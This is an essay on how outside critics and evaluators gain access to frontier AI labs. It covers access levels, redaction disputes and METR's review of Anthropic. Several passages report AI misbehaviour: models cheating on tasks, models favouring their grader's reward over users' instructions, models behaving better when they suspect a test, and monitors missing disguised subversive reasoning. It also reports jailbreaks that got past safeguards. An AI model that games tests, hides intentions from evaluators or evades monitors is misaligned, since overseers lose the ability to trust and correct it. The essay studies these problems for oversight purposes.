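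The violation counts depend partly on judgement, because three AI models classified each answer as breaking the Spec or not, and their classifications matched only moderately. The method also misses any fault that leads every model to the same bad answer. Some of the researchers worked for a competitor of OpenAI, but that matters less than usual because anyone can repeat the study on public models. At an assumed 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer and $10 per million tokens, the 3.6 million answers would cost about $36,000, which a small research grant could cover.

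Public access is also enough to compare a specification with a model's behaviour, as long as the critic runs enough tests to estimate a failure rate. But a lab can close the account of someone who keeps trying to make its model misbehave. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith research, which would make this access more secure.

It is harder to check that the published text is the one the lab used in training. In November 2025 Richard Weiss, an outsider, got part of the way without help. He prompted Claude Opus 4.5 many times and pieced together a long document about its character from the passages that kept recurring. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that it was based on a real document used in training, and the company published a new constitution two months later. Weiss could recover the text because the model had memorised much of it, but he still needed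 Anthropic to confirm it.

To check a lab's published constitution properly, a critic would have to compare it with the version in the training system, including any more detailed instructions for the people or models that grade answers. The critic would also need to ask staff which models the document covers. Anthropic's constitution, for example, applies to its general-access models, and the company has said that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

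### Attacking a safety claim

If a lab argues that a model is safe to release because it did badly on a set of hacking tests, a critic could try to show that the tests understated the model's ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A low score at the smaller budget would have been accurate but a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do.

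Scores can also be too high. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks it appeared to have solved. A critic can find errors like this only by reading the records of individual attempts.

The critic could look for a counterexample instead of disputing the tests. OpenAI says the AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single pattern that got past its safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. To find a jailbreak like this, a critic needs skill, time and access to the model with its normal safeguards switched on. Early access helps mainly because the lab can fix the problem before release.

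A critic can also accept the evidence and dispute the inference. For example, if a model failed at two-hour hacking tasks, it doesn't follow that a team of 50 copies would fail if given a week. This kind of criticism requires little access if the lab publishes its whole argument.

Finding what the lab left out takes the most access, because the critic doesn't know in advance what to ask for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which three researchers carried out in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, so they had little chance of answering any other question, even a more important one.

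Talking to staff is the best way for critics to find what they have missed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She criticised OpenAI's current programme because none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but if one of those employees wanted to report something awkward, the company would have to know about the conversation first.

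The table gives the least access that would usually be enough for each task.

| Task | Least access |
|---|---|
| Find contradictions and gaps in a specification | The published text |
| Compare the text with behaviour | Ordinary use of the model, on a large scale |
| Check which text the lab used in training | Training records and staff interviews |
| Attack the inference in a safety claim | The lab's full argument |
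| Find a counterexample | The model, with its normal safeguards and enough computing |
| Attack the evidence | Records of individual tests, including the model's reasoning |
| Find what the lab left out | Internal models and logs, unpublished results and staff interviews |

### Models that suspect a test

Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a model just before release is not enough. A dangerous model may cause harm inside the lab before anyone plans to release it. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the lab monitors it everywhere it runs. Finally, the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual.

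Models now commonly recognize that they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. In 2026 Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) by leading it to believe that a high score might block its release or cause the lab to remove some of its abilities. According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples.

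These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend. GPT-5.5 answered the questions correctly despite its suspicions, so Apollo found little sign of sandbagging. But a critic can no longer assume that good behavior in a test means good behavior elsewhere. Hobbhahn also reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it.

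If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and normally otherwise, then

*measured rate of misbehaviour = real rate × (1 − share of tests it recognises)*

If a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, a critic would measure a rate of about 1% if the model recognised 52% of the tests. If it recognised 95%, the measured rate would be 0.1%, and a critic who ran 500 tests would have about a 61% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The critic can't reliably correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

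A critic who can read the model's full reasoning can at least see when the model writes that it suspects a test. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this access for some tests since GPT-5. White-box access (to the model's internal workings) may reveal suspicions that the model doesn't write down. Logs of real work inside the lab are better still because nobody staged that work as a test, although the model may have mistaken it for one.

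IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that outside evaluators, including the American government's centre, lack the time and access to test models properly. It also warns that competition may push labs towards models whose reasoning people can't read, and urges policymakers to require reasoning that outsiders can monitor. If models' reasoning became unreadable, giving critics all of it would be much less useful.

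### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI shows how the access a critic needs can vary even within one safety argument. Apollo is looking for "subversion", which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as a model's attempts to undermine the systems that align or control it or its successors. It argues that a developer can continue safely only if it can confidently make four claims:

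1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while working inside the lab.
4. The lab would detect reasoning about subversion.

In text quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI promises to give Apollo selected models and training checkpoints (copies saved during training), relevant training data, and records of how staff intervened for the first stage. OpenAI says Apollo will also see test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and will talk to researchers who can explain the context.

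**Training.** Apollo could search the training records for cases in which a model earned a high reward after deceiving or disabling a check. One clear case would refute the claim. Checkpoints would help show when a habit began. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work in which Apollo and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what their grader would reward over their users' instructions. Testing only the finished model would not have revealed that change.

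Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had limited the work to one part of one model's training. This complaint matters most here. Apollo could still find a counterexample in that part, but finding none would not rule one out in the rest of the training.

To test a model, Apollo needs its full reasoning and enough computing power to try many kinds of attack. In OpenAI's wording, the claim is only that strong tests "do not elicit subversion", which would be true of a model that recognised every test and hid its intentions. Apollo's October wording is better because it is about the model's tendencies, though it is much harder to prove.

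**Internal use.** Flagged behaviour is a good place to look for a counterexample. To support the claim, though, Apollo would also need a sample of the sessions that the monitors did not flag, since a successful attempt might be among them. If it checked a random sample and found nothing, then, with 95% confidence,

*highest plausible rate of attempts ≈ 3 ÷ number of sessions checked*

Even after finding no attempt in 3,000 sampled sessions, as many as 0.1% of all sessions could still contain one. If OpenAI's models had worked through 10 million sessions, up to 10,000 of them could contain an attempt. Sampling therefore can't show that attempts never happen, and OpenAI has to rely on automatic monitors that read everything.

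**Detection.** The value of those monitors depends on the fourth claim. Apollo would need to run them on transcripts that contain subversive reasoning, some of it disguised, and measure how many they miss. If the monitors miss most disguised reasoning, a clean record of internal use means very little. The tests would also deserve less weight, since Apollo might be missing the same kind of reasoning there.

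EconoTimes reported that Nightingale's researchers said the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. That worry is fair if a definitive result means confirming the claims. Apollo could still refute one of them, and its list of what it couldn't check would help guide the next critic.

### Access levels and assurance levels

"Employee-like access" can mean many things, as the argument over OpenAI's programme shows. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed a more exact vocabulary, which separates access to the model, information about it, and time. They then defined three levels:

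- **AL1:** black-box access, in which the evaluator sees only what goes into the model and what comes out, with minimal information.
- **AL2:** grey-box access, which reveals some of the model's inner workings, with substantial information.
- **AL3:** white-box access, which reveals the internals in full, with comprehensive information.

More time lets evaluators design their own tests and repeat ones that went wrong. Outside reviewers have had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days, so Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI is generous by comparison. Transluce says its staff will see a handful of models (at least one of them internal) and their raw reasoning, as well as selected tests, many old transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety case. That access probably puts the pilot around AL2.

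Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. They recommend the lowest level, AAL-1, as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend that the most advanced companies move soon to AAL-2, in which auditors see more private information and look at risks across the whole company.

A reviewer could have white-box access to a model and still provide little assurance about the company. A reviewer can't learn from the model's internals whether managers ignored a warning or how much computing power a secret project used. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. They also want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse when those stop being true. A critic's refutation should do the same, since the lab may have fixed the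 fault.

### What more access is worth

Goyal and colleagues measured how far a reviewer can make up for poor access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it got, and how large the probe was.

In the simplest task, probes estimated whether a model treated two groups differently on average. Access to the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the bias is in the outputs, which the probe already had access to.

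Another task simulated a dishonest company that sometimes responded to an auditor's query with the model's answer to a different query. Probes given only the model's final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. They did better with more access to the model's internals, because false internal signals are harder to match to the query than a false answer is. A critic worried about this kind of deception therefore can't solve the problem by asking for more queries.

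The most relevant task for AI labs was detecting lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe finds a random lie more suspicious than a random honest reply (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The averages were:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
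| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts was therefore slightly better than access to 30 times as many transcripts without the layer. Seeing further layers added almost nothing on average. For this narrow task, a lab could reasonably use this to argue for limited access. But the benefit varied a lot between models. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model and only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, so a rule based on one model could be wrong for another.

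The probes were also much worse at spotting unfamiliar kinds of lies. Even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. On some new kinds they scored close to chance, and more data or access sometimes lowered the score.

The study gives no formula for the minimum access an audit needs. Goyal and colleagues describe each score as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, since a better method might score higher. Even that bound isn't strict in the charts that compare resources, because they show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which will slightly inflate the scores. The first two tasks also used tiny models, far simpler than the models frontier labs sell.

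In a more realistic test in 2025, Anthropic secretly trained a model to exploit the biases of the system that graded it, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data succeeded, and the one that could only query the model failed. One failure is weak evidence, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the exercise can't show how much each helped. Still, it supports giving critics more access than a customer has when they are looking for a hidden goal.

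### Where access comes from

A lab can consent to give a critic access, as Anthropic and others did for METR's pilot in early 2026. Consent is quick and can be very broad, but the lab can withdraw it.

A contract fixes some of the terms of access. OpenAI's contract with Transluce entitles the evaluator to six weeks with certain models and documents, but not to anything else it later finds it needs. An evaluator could sue if a lab broke the contract, but a small nonprofit probably wouldn't, and the contract would expire long before the case ended.

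A government or foundation that funds a lab's project could require the lab to open its records to critics. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government purchases, especially in health and defence. A public research fund supported by labs could also ask them for access as well as money. These conditions wouldn't work on a lab willing to give up the contract or the good publicity.

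**Licence conditions** are much stronger, because a company that refuses access can lose its right to operate, as a nuclear plant operator can. Frontier labs don't need a licence, so this is not yet an option for them.

**Statute.** A law can give critics access whether or not the lab wants anything from them. Europe has gone furthest.

### European powers

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. For an evaluation, the Office can require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry it out. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum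 fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is more than Britain's AI Security Institute can demand. An outside critic could benefit by becoming one of the appointed experts, but the Office would choose the experts and the questions. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Office might struggle to examine a model that a lab uses only for its own research. Several of Apollo's claims apply to such models.

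The Digital Services Act lets researchers choose their own research questions. A researcher who wants private data from a very large platform or search engine applies to the regulator in the country where the service has its European base (Ireland, for OpenAI). The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

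ChatGPT joined the list of covered services in August 2026, and most duties begin four months after a company receives notice, so this route is only just opening. It covers research on systemic risks to people in the EU, such as harm to health or elections. That probably includes a request for anonymised records of how ChatGPT answers people in a mental health crisis, but probably not a request for checkpoints to see whether training rewarded subversion.

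Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X had been required to provide that access for more than two years. A critic of an AI lab who waited that long would receive data about a model few people still used.

### Who pays for computing

Access is of little use to a critic who can't afford to run the model. A test of 50 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, could use 5 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $25,000. With the limit of 100 million tokens that the AI Security Institute used, the test could cost $250,000. That would take a large part of an average grant from Britain's Alignment Project, and the critic might need to repeat the test on several checkpoints.

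Goyal and colleagues found that extra computing usually helped little in detecting lies or manipulation, but they measured computing by the size of the auditor's probe, which never had more than 200,000 parameters. Running a frontier model as an agent for hours is a very different use of computing, so labs should not cite this finding to justify small computing allowances for critics.

Labs currently usually pay for the computing that outside evaluators use, as OpenAI does for Transluce and Apollo. This is less worrying than paying evaluators a fee, because nobody at the evaluator receives the money as income. A lab could still weaken a review by providing too little computing or providing it late.

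Outside funding only partly solves this. A public research council could buy its critics computers that can run any open-weight model. A closed model usually runs only on machines that the lab owns or rents, so the critic has to buy access from the lab or a cloud company that works with it. The lab may then be able to see the critic's queries, which would let it prepare a reply or even train its next model to pass the same tests.

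A fund could make critics less dependent on the labs by buying computing for them from the labs at a published price. Without such a fund, the critic's contract should guarantee an amount of computing before the work starts, let the critic decide how to use it, and keep the records of the critic's tests away from the staff who train the models.

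## Confidentiality and the right to publish

A critic with good access to a lab will learn some things that ought to stay secret, and somebody has to decide which of them to cut from the critic's report before publication. At present the lab usually decides, which gives it some control over what its critic can publish.

### The secrets at stake

Model weights are the easiest case, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards, and a critic can describe the model's faults without publishing the weights. Customer data are almost as simple, because a reviewer may need to read real conversations but can publish counts and made-up examples that show the same fault.

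Dangerous knowledge is harder to handle because some of it stays dangerous longer. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A critic could treat a jailbreak the same way, but instructions for making a nerve agent would be just as dangerous after 90 days.

Training methods are among a lab's most valuable commercial secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A lab whose methods are eight months ahead could therefore train an equally good model with about half its rivals' computing. That advantage fades as rivals catch up, so these secrets rarely need permanent protection.

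Reviewers also have secrets to protect, chiefly test questions, which a lab might train its next model on, even by accident. Bucknall and colleagues say that, for this reason, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning test, and not on the fully hidden version.

A lab should have no right to remove facts that are merely embarrassing, because adversarial reviewers spend much of their time looking for them. For example, one complaint in METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one (METR, 2026). Publishing that hurt nobody except Anthropic.

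### Why evidence about risk is often a trade secret

One sentence in a review can contain several kinds of secret. Suppose a reviewer writes that a new way of rewarding a model made it twice as likely to deceive its grader. Publishing that sentence would reveal the fault to the public, but also the training method to rivals. Cutting it to protect the method would also hide the fault.

Training data raises the same problem. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this is less impressive if the training data included many such drawings. To find out whether a model has learned a dangerous skill or is repeating something it has seen, a reviewer may have to examine data that the lab spent a lot of money collecting.

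The overlap is largest when the risk is that AI will speed up AI research. A reviewer has to know how quickly the lab's methods are improving and what is slowing them down, and a competitor would want to know both. A person familiar with past dealings between labs and evaluators told Reuters that the overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, ran into this problem. Anthropic had invited METR to look at its internal data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment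 but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw figures on training, computing and staffing, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

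That figure depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year of work at Anthropic would produce about 13 months of progress at the old rate, and at 2.9, about 35 months. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR thought that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

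METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is now moving twice as fast, it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers had seen "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

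Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. However, it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

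Anthropic also narrowed the review partway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact, and readers know about the check only because METR told them. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

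### What readers lost

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern. METR's findings are worrying because AI may be improving faster than people can make it safe, and publishing Anthropic's methods could speed up other developers. But nearly everything a lab knows about its own research could help a competitor, so the same reason could justify removing almost any evidence, including evidence that the lab had misled people.

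In October, Anthropic said evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" that the company could not fully publish itself. Three weeks later, readers got the conclusions without most of the evidence. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

The loss matters more because much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have concluded from the same figures that the speed-up was small, or that a bottleneck was close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the unpublished case was stronger than the published one. He may be right, but readers can't check. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at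 all.

In September, Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. By November, METR was asking readers of its own work to accept such judgement.

The review revealed uncertainty that Anthropic had left out of its public August risk report. Anthropic wrote there that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public sentence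 was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out the omission.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review, which covered another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything it liked. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can require cuts but cannot block publication. Losing the veto matters even if Anthropic never used it, because a reviewer who knows that the client can block a report has a reason to write one the client will accept.

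A right to redact can also do little harm. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what was cut from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of these cuts affected METR's conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report, so METR could judge whether the company had hidden anything important from the public. For the February 2026 risk report, METR noted that Anthropic had relied heavily on non-public evidence but did not assess whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

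METR's review of Anthropic's February report is a good example of a reviewer preserving its criticism. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review to match. METR published both reviews and told readers to use the original. If it had published only the update, Anthropic could have removed the criticism by fixing the report first.

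The labs promised more in public than they offered in negotiations. In September Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

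Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. This is reasonable as a check for mistakes, but new firms are also the most anxious to be hired again. A right to comment would let Anthropic catch the same mistakes.

OpenAI told Reuters that it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and reviewers can say so when the cuts are large. Apollo must have employees' statements confirmed or establish them independently, which protects OpenAI from rumours. But if an employee says in private that managers ignored a warning, and no document records it, OpenAI can keep the statement out of the report by not confirming it. Apollo has been free to complain publicly about the limits on its access, and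 has done so.

The labs have reason to fear leaks. In August, METR (2026) reported two attacks. In March, attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models, and in May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several labs is an obvious target.

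Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Observers would make it much harder for staff to speak frankly, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals. A ban on working at two labs at once makes sense for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR could no longer compare labs as it did in its pilot. METR wrote a separate private report for each company in that pilot, which is a simple way to stop one lab from learning another's secrets.

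The time limit on redactions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would be especially useful for METR's November assessment. If the missing evidence came out in 18 months, it would be too late to change any decision about the models of 2026, but experts could check whether METR had read it well and would know how far to trust its next judgement. Under the letter's list of permitted grounds, the lab would also have to state what harm each redaction prevents, but the letter does not specify who decides when a lab and an evaluator disagree about whether a ground applies.

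### How other fields handle secrets

In the United States, bank examiners' reports and ratings are confidential, and a bank generally may not publish even its own. Regulators fear that depositors who heard about a problem would withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail before it could fix the problem. Secrecy also makes bankers more willing to show examiners bad news. But outsiders can't tell whether the examiners are doing a good job. The public learned about examiners' 31 unresolved warnings to Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed.

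An AI lab can't suffer a run the way a bank can, so the argument for secrecy is weaker for labs. It may also be weaker for banks than regulators once thought. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators published stress-test results for 19 large American banks by name. Ten needed more capital, but the results calmed investors, who had feared worse.

**Managed access.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, one member country can demand an inspection of almost any site in another. The inspected country may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers. It can limit chemical analysis to tests for banned substances or their traces, and it can admit inspectors to only some buildings, provided the inspectors choose which. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort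 to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

An AI lab could do something similar. An evaluator might pick 20 training runs at random, and the lab could show the dates, the safety tests and who approved them, while redacting the names and settings of its methods. The evaluator would still see whether the lab had skipped a test. This works for narrow questions, but it would have helped METR much less, because METR needed to know how well the methods worked. The convention's version is also largely untested, because no country requested one of these inspections in the treaty's first 25 years.

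**Cleared advocates.** Some British courts hear secret evidence about a person in closed session, without that person or their lawyers. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, sees the evidence and argues on the person's behalf. The advocate can challenge a weak claim or argue that the government should disclose more. But after seeing the secret material, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission, and so may never learn of an innocent explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that the government must tell terrorism suspects placed under restrictions enough about the allegations to answer them.

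A cleared critic could likewise read the evidence that Anthropic removed and argue for publishing more of it. But like a special advocate, the critic could not show an estimate of research speed to an outside economist who might know exactly what is wrong with it. The 2009 ruling suggests that, at a minimum, readers should always get enough of the evidence to dispute the conclusion.

**Secure computation.** None of these methods hides the reviewer's tests from the lab. Bucknall and colleagues define a "mutual privacy" problem as one in which both of these overlaps exist:

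*what the lab keeps secret ∩ what the evaluator needs to know*

*what the evaluator keeps secret ∩ what the lab needs to know*

A lab may want to hide how it built a model, even if the evaluator needs some of those details to explain what the model does. The evaluator wants to keep its questions secret, but the lab may need to see them to fix a fault. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current methods neglect the evaluator's need for confidentiality.

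Cryptography can let two parties run a computation together without either seeing the other's data. The lab contributes the model, the evaluator contributes the questions, and only an agreed result comes out, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly. This method protects both sides very well, but it is slow. In 2023 researchers ran a small open model, LLaMA-7B, this way and needed about five minutes for each token. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would have taken about three and a half days.

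Secure chips are far faster. They process the model and the questions in a sealed part of the machine that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The evaluator has to trust the chip's design, however, and in 2025 academics defeated several such protections with cheap equipment attached to a computer's memory. Their attack needed physical access to the machine, which a lab or its cloud provider has.

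Both techniques suit a fixed set of questions with a numerical score, but they would have been little use for conducting METR's interviews or interpreting its evidence.

### A redaction dispute with three possible judges

Imagine a reviewer whose draft report on a lab contains four findings:

- The lab had promised to test a model for help with biological weapons before its score on an internal benchmark passed a certain level. It ran the test six weeks late.
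- The model reached that level early because of a new training method, which the draft describes.
- The reviewer got past the model's safeguards with a prompt that the draft quotes.
- An engineer, whom the draft names, had warned managers that the test was overdue.

The lab wants to remove all four. It argues that even the six-week delay is sensitive, because rivals could use it to work out how effective the new method is.

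If the lab decides what to remove, the reviewer can publish only a general conclusion, perhaps that the lab should improve its testing, and a note that the lab removed evidence important to that conclusion. Readers can't tell whether the missing evidence concerns a broken promise or a minor record-keeping problem.

If the reviewer decides, it will probably remove the prompt and the engineer's name without argument, but it may well keep the method, because that explains the delay. The public and the lab's competitors then both get the full account. The lab will share less next time, and other labs will notice. METR recognised this pressure in November, noting that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

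A neutral arbiter would read the full draft, ask the lab what harm each passage could do, and ask the reviewer what readers would misunderstand if that passage were removed. The arbiter might agree that stating the exact length of the delay reveals something about the method, but reject that as a reason to hide a broken promise.

| Finding | Lab decides | Reviewer decides | Arbiter decides |
|---|---|---|---|
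| Late test | Hidden | Six weeks late | More than a month late |
| Training method | Hidden | Described in full | "A change in training", with details after 18 months |
| Way past the safeguards | Hidden | Public, without the prompt | Public, without the prompt |
| Engineer's warning | Hidden | Public, without the name | Public, without the name, if the engineer agrees |

Under the arbiter's version, readers learn that the lab broke its promise, roughly how badly, and that somebody had warned it, while rivals learn very little. The engineer gets a say because colleagues might guess who gave the warning even if the engineer isn't named.

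Arbitration has drawbacks as well. The arbiter would need to understand AI training well enough to notice a false claim of secrecy, and most people with that knowledge work for labs or evaluators. Somebody could also steal the secrets from the arbiter's office. And a lab could use the process to delay a report until its model was on sale. A short deadline, say ten working days, would help. After that, the reviewer could publish everything except the passages still in dispute, and list the lab's stated grounds for withholding each one.

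The arbiter should not depend on either side for its next appointment. A single fixed term, funded by a levy, would prevent this, as it would for an inspector. HEI's reanalysis of the air-pollution data shows that specialists can check confidential records and publish a useful answer without releasing the records, though Harvard had asked for the reanalysis.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, requested the unredacted METR report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. Writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the missing information was too commercially sensitive to share, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

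The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. He is right in principle, and Anthropic's stated worry about other developers does not explain why a committee could not keep the material confidential. The MPs would need expert advisers to get much from the evidence, and they have little practical power to force an American company to hand it over. Congress has more power to do so, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that it subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see what METR saw whether or not the company agreed.
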